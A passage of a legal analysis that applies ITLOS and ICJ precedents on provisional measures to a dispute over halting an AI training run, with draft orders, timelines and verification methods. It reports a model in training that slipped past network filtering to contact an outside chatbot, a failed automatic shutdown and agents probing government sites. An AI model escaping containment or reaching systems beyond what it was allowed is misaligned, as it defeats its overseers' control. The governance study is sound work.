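An incident at OpenAI weakens the comparison between a training run and a half-built pulp mill. On 20 September 2026, a model in training that was supposed to be working offline found a gap in the company's network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A half-built mill cannot pollute a river as a finished one can, but a model can affect other people's systems before its release because developers now let models use software tools during training.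 Still, contacting a chatbot is not serious harm, and judges who followed the MOX order would want evidence that something much worse was likely to happen soon.

That leaves irreparable prejudice, which depends on how much of a training run anyone can undo.

### Whether training is reversible

B argues that if A wins the case, the company can delete the trained model, which is far easier than dismantling a pulp mill. The model consists of numbers called weights, which the company keeps in files.

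Deleting the files would not remove everything the run had produced. The company's engineers would still know which data and methods had worked and could train a similar model more quickly. An employee or a spy might have copied the weights, and nobody can prove that no copy exists. The company might also have trained other models on this one's output, and those models could have picked up some of its abilities.

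The special chamber in the Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire case accepted a similar argument about knowledge of the seabed. But Côte d'Ivoire had a plausible claim to the seabed itself, and therefore to exclusive information about it. State A has no such claim to a foreign company's research. It would have to argue that the treaty gives every party a right to keep anyone from learning how to build a forbidden model, and that State A permanently loses this right once a company has learned it. This argument works well if the treaty aims to stop such models from existing, but is much weaker if the treaty only regulates how companies use them.

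The chamber's other reason, that drilling permanently changes the seabed, has no real counterpart in a data centre.

A company gains less lasting knowledge from repeating a familiar method on a larger scale than from trying a new one, so the judges should ask what it expects to learn from the run.

A halt is also reversible, which helps State A. Developers save checkpoints during training and can usually resume from the latest one. OpenAI's pause, for instance, lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company did not resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, and instead planned a new run with better alignment. It chose to do this and was not technically required to, but it means a developer can lose more than the days a pause lasts.

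Suppose state A asks a tribunal to halt a company's training run in state B. If B loses the case, it can delete the weights, and if B wins, the company can resume the halted run. The judges would have to compare the harms these steps can't repair, which are the time B loses during a halt and the spread of knowledge and copies that A faces if the run continues. Much of the irreparable risk comes from copying and releasing the weights. A tribunal can restrict both without stopping the computation, but only a halt would prevent the company from learning more.

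### How much of the run would be over

Under the Article 290(5) procedure, State A notifies B of its request on day 10 and waits 14 days before it can go to the tribunal. If the judges then take 28 days, as ITLOS did in the tuna case, the order arrives on day 52:

10 + 14 + 28 = 52, and 52 ÷ 90 ≈ 58%

By then the company has used about 1.44 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Each additional unit of computation usually improves a model less than the one before, so the checkpoint from day 52 may already have more than 58% of the improvement expected from the full run.

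The table compares this with other procedures, always assuming that A acts on day 10.

| Procedure | Order arrives | Share of run completed |
|---|---|---|
| ICJ, as slow as in Pulp Mills (70 days) | Day 80 | 89% |
| Two-week wait, then 28 days | Day 52 | 58% |
| No wait, then 28 days | Day 38 | 42% |
| No wait, ruling announced at the end of a MOX-style hearing (11 days) | Day 21 | 23% |
| ICJ, as fast as in LaGrand (1 day) | Day 11 | 12% |

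The fourth row uses the timetable of the MOX case. Ireland made its request on 9 November 2001, and four days later the president's order, ITLOS's *MOX Plant (Order of 13 November 2001)* (2001), set the hearing for 19 and 20 November. The tribunal issued its order on provisional measures 13 days after the hearing ended. Judges in an AI case could announce the measures at the end of the hearing and publish their reasons later.

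An AI treaty could also drop the two-week wait. UNCLOS includes it to give the parties time to agree on another court, so a treaty with only one tribunal would not need it. Even the ITLOS procedural rules (2020) let a state apply at any time if both sides agree.

Advance notice would help most. If companies had to register large runs 45 days before they began, and State A objected within three days, even the slow 42-day procedure would produce an order by the planned start. Thirty days' notice would be too short for that procedure. A delay would also harm the company less, because it would not yet have spent anything on the computation.

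In the meantime, an AI treaty could let the tribunal's president order restraint from day 10, for up to two weeks. The ITLOS president can ask for restraint only after a state has filed its request. Halting the run automatically when a request is filed would be even faster, but a rival government could then stop any run by filing a weak case, so it would be safer to have a judge look at the request first.

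A smaller bench might also help. ITLOS has a Chamber of Summary Procedure that can prescribe measures when too few judges are available, and a party then has 15 days to ask the full tribunal to review them. A tribunal for AI disputes could send every urgent request to a similar chamber whose judges already had security clearance and some technical training.

Stopping the run would take far less time than obtaining the order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system connects all research jobs in which a model generates output, including those used in training. The 35-second figure may not apply to pretraining, a different kind of job in which a model learns from existing text.

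Such systems can fail. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that staff would pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a safety alert was false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). During the September incident, an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reported. That delay hardly matters to a tribunal that has taken 42 days, but it could matter a great deal in an emergency, for which any court would be too slow.

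State B's government also needs the legal power to make the company stop. The treaty should require each party to pass a law granting this power in advance, because otherwise B might spend the remaining 38 days of the run in its own courts, arguing with the company.

### Five draft orders

Each of the following drafts adapts one of the earlier cases to the dispute between States A and B.

**A cap at the last agreed level (Southern Bluefin Tuna)**

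> States A and B shall ensure that no training run uses more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the last limit they both accepted, unless they agree otherwise.

This order would spare the judges from deciding whose capability tests were right. But the company's run would have reached the cap on day 36. By day 52 it would be 44% over, so the order would stop the run entirely. The company could keep its day-36 checkpoint, but the judges would have to decide what happens to the later ones. In the tuna case, ITLOS made the parties count Japan's experimental catch against their quotas. Deducting the excess computation from the company's next run would be less useful, because the forbidden model would still exist.

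A cap is probably the easiest of the restraints to verify. Inspectors could estimate the computation from the number of chips, their hours of use and the electricity they consumed, without seeing the model's code or weights. They would still have to check that the company was not splitting the run among several data centres. A fixed cap would also become less effective over time, because the same amount of computation produces better models as methods improve.

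**An exchange of information (MOX Plant)**

> States A and B shall consult at once to exchange information about the model's likely capabilities, monitor the risks of the run and devise measures to prevent serious harm.

A could tell whether B's documents arrived on time, but not whether B had left anything out. The tribunal should therefore name the documents it wants. Some companies may already have them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). A dated log of safety alerts, with the staff's response to each, would also be useful and fairly short.

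Secrecy is a bigger problem here than under a cap. The full results of a cyberattack test might describe unfixed flaws that State A could use against B. B could send the scores and test methods but leave out the working attacks. A few of A's experts could then read the rest in a secure room, without taking copies.

**An independent evaluation with a deadline (Johor Strait)**

> Two experts from each state and a fifth appointed by the tribunal shall test the model and report within 30 days. Until they report, State B shall pause the run and prevent anyone from releasing the weights or copying them out of the company's data centre.

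The fifth expert prevents an even split, which could have left the Johor study without a result. The pause makes this order stricter than the real one, which let Singapore continue reclaiming land. If the company kept training, the experts would report on day 82 about a checkpoint from day 52, with only eight days of the run left. A pause would delay the end of the run from day 90 to day 120. A compromise would be a ten-day test with no pause, followed by shorter tests of later checkpoints, though ten days might be too short to find out what the model can do.

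The experts would need to know that they were testing the right model. The company could give them a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash cannot prove that the file came from the disputed run, so the experts would also need the training records. They would have to give the model good tools and try hard to bring out its abilities, because a careless test would understate them and so favour the company.

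This order would give outsiders the closest access to the model. They could work on the company's premises and take away only their findings. The testing also carries some risk. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's September pause covered evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools, as well as training.

**A bar on new runs only (Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire)**

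> State B shall ensure that nobody starts a new training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The present run may continue, up to 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, under strict monitoring.

This order does not suit State A well, because A's complaint is about the present run. The special chamber let Ghana continue existing work partly because abandoned equipment might deteriorate and pollute the sea. A checkpoint does not deteriorate, so B could rely only on the harm from delay. The order would make more sense if A accepted the present model but feared the next one.

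The limit on the present run is necessary because the company could otherwise extend that run indefinitely and never start a "new" one. The order should also exempt safer replacements. Without this exemption, a bar like this one would have let OpenAI continue training the model that had reached the chatbot but not replace it with a safer one.

Inspectors would need a register of existing runs and some way to find unregistered ones, so they would have to watch every large data centre in State B. They would learn when companies planned to train and on what scale, which is commercially sensitive, but they would not need the model weights. Strict monitoring would also use computing power. As a rough guide, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI puts the computing overhead of its own monitoring at 20%.

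**Refusal, with the developer proceeding at its own risk (Pulp Mills)**

> The tribunal orders no measures. State B bears the risk that the final judgment will require the company to delete the model.

The threat of deletion means little unless deletion is still possible at judgment, perhaps two years later. Nobody could recall the weights if the company had published them by then. If millions of people were using the model, B would argue that deletion was disproportionate, as Uruguay did about tearing down a working mill. Before refusing provisional measures, the judges should therefore ask B to undertake that the company will not publish the weights and will keep a list of every copy.

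B could also promise that the company would train offline. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Inspectors could check the list of copies and the network connections without learning much about the model, so this order would intrude least on the company's secrets.

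The ITLOS rules would also allow State A to make another request based on new facts. An evaluation like the one that moved Astra from "might" to "meets" would surely count as a new fact.

A tribunal can combine measures. On these facts, the independent evaluation seems the most likely to persuade the judges, because no outsider has tested the new model, and ITLOS counted a similar gap against Singapore. The judges would probably disagree about the pause. The ban on releasing or copying the weights should be easier to accept, since on day 52 the company still has 38 days of training left before it has a finished model to release.

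### Objections to ordering a halt

State B's best objection is that rivals outside the case could keep training. This has already happened with a voluntary pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, while Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. The Next Web reported that Anthropic relied on its own 186-page risk report. A tribunal could bind both A and B, as ITLOS bound all three tuna-fishing countries, but it could not bind a State C that had not joined the treaty. If C's companies were close behind, a long halt might let them build the dangerous model first. The judges would then have good reason to order the evaluation without the pause.

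A related objection is that State A might sue to help its own companies. The tribunal could require A to guarantee in advance that it would compensate the company in B for idle chips, but money would not restore a lost lead. To limit that damage, the order could expire after 30 days unless the experts found a danger. A would then gain little from bringing a weak case.

Governments may also refuse to let foreign judges interfere with a technology they consider vital to their security. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. The law offers no remedy against a government determined to defy an order, as France showed in 1973. But the same week, Trump had agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers.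 Governments that reject a halt might therefore accept an exchange of information, and closed hearings would make that easier.

The judges' lack of expertise is a less serious problem. The ITLOS rules let the tribunal commission an expert opinion, and both sides may comment on it. The judges would only have to decide whether the dispute was serious enough to justify waiting for a proper test, which is closer to their usual work than deciding how capable the model was. However, their experts would need recent experience, because methods for testing models soon go out of date.

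A harder problem is that the company holds nearly all the evidence. ITLOS may call on a party to produce evidence at any time, and may gather evidence itself at the place the case concerns. If B refused to let anyone test the checkpoint, the judges could treat the refusal as a reason to order the pause. They should not rely on the company's documents alone, even if the documents are honest. After the September incident, OpenAI said its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", IANS reported. An expert who had read only the safety case could easily have made the same assumption, while one with access to the system might have found that it was wrong.
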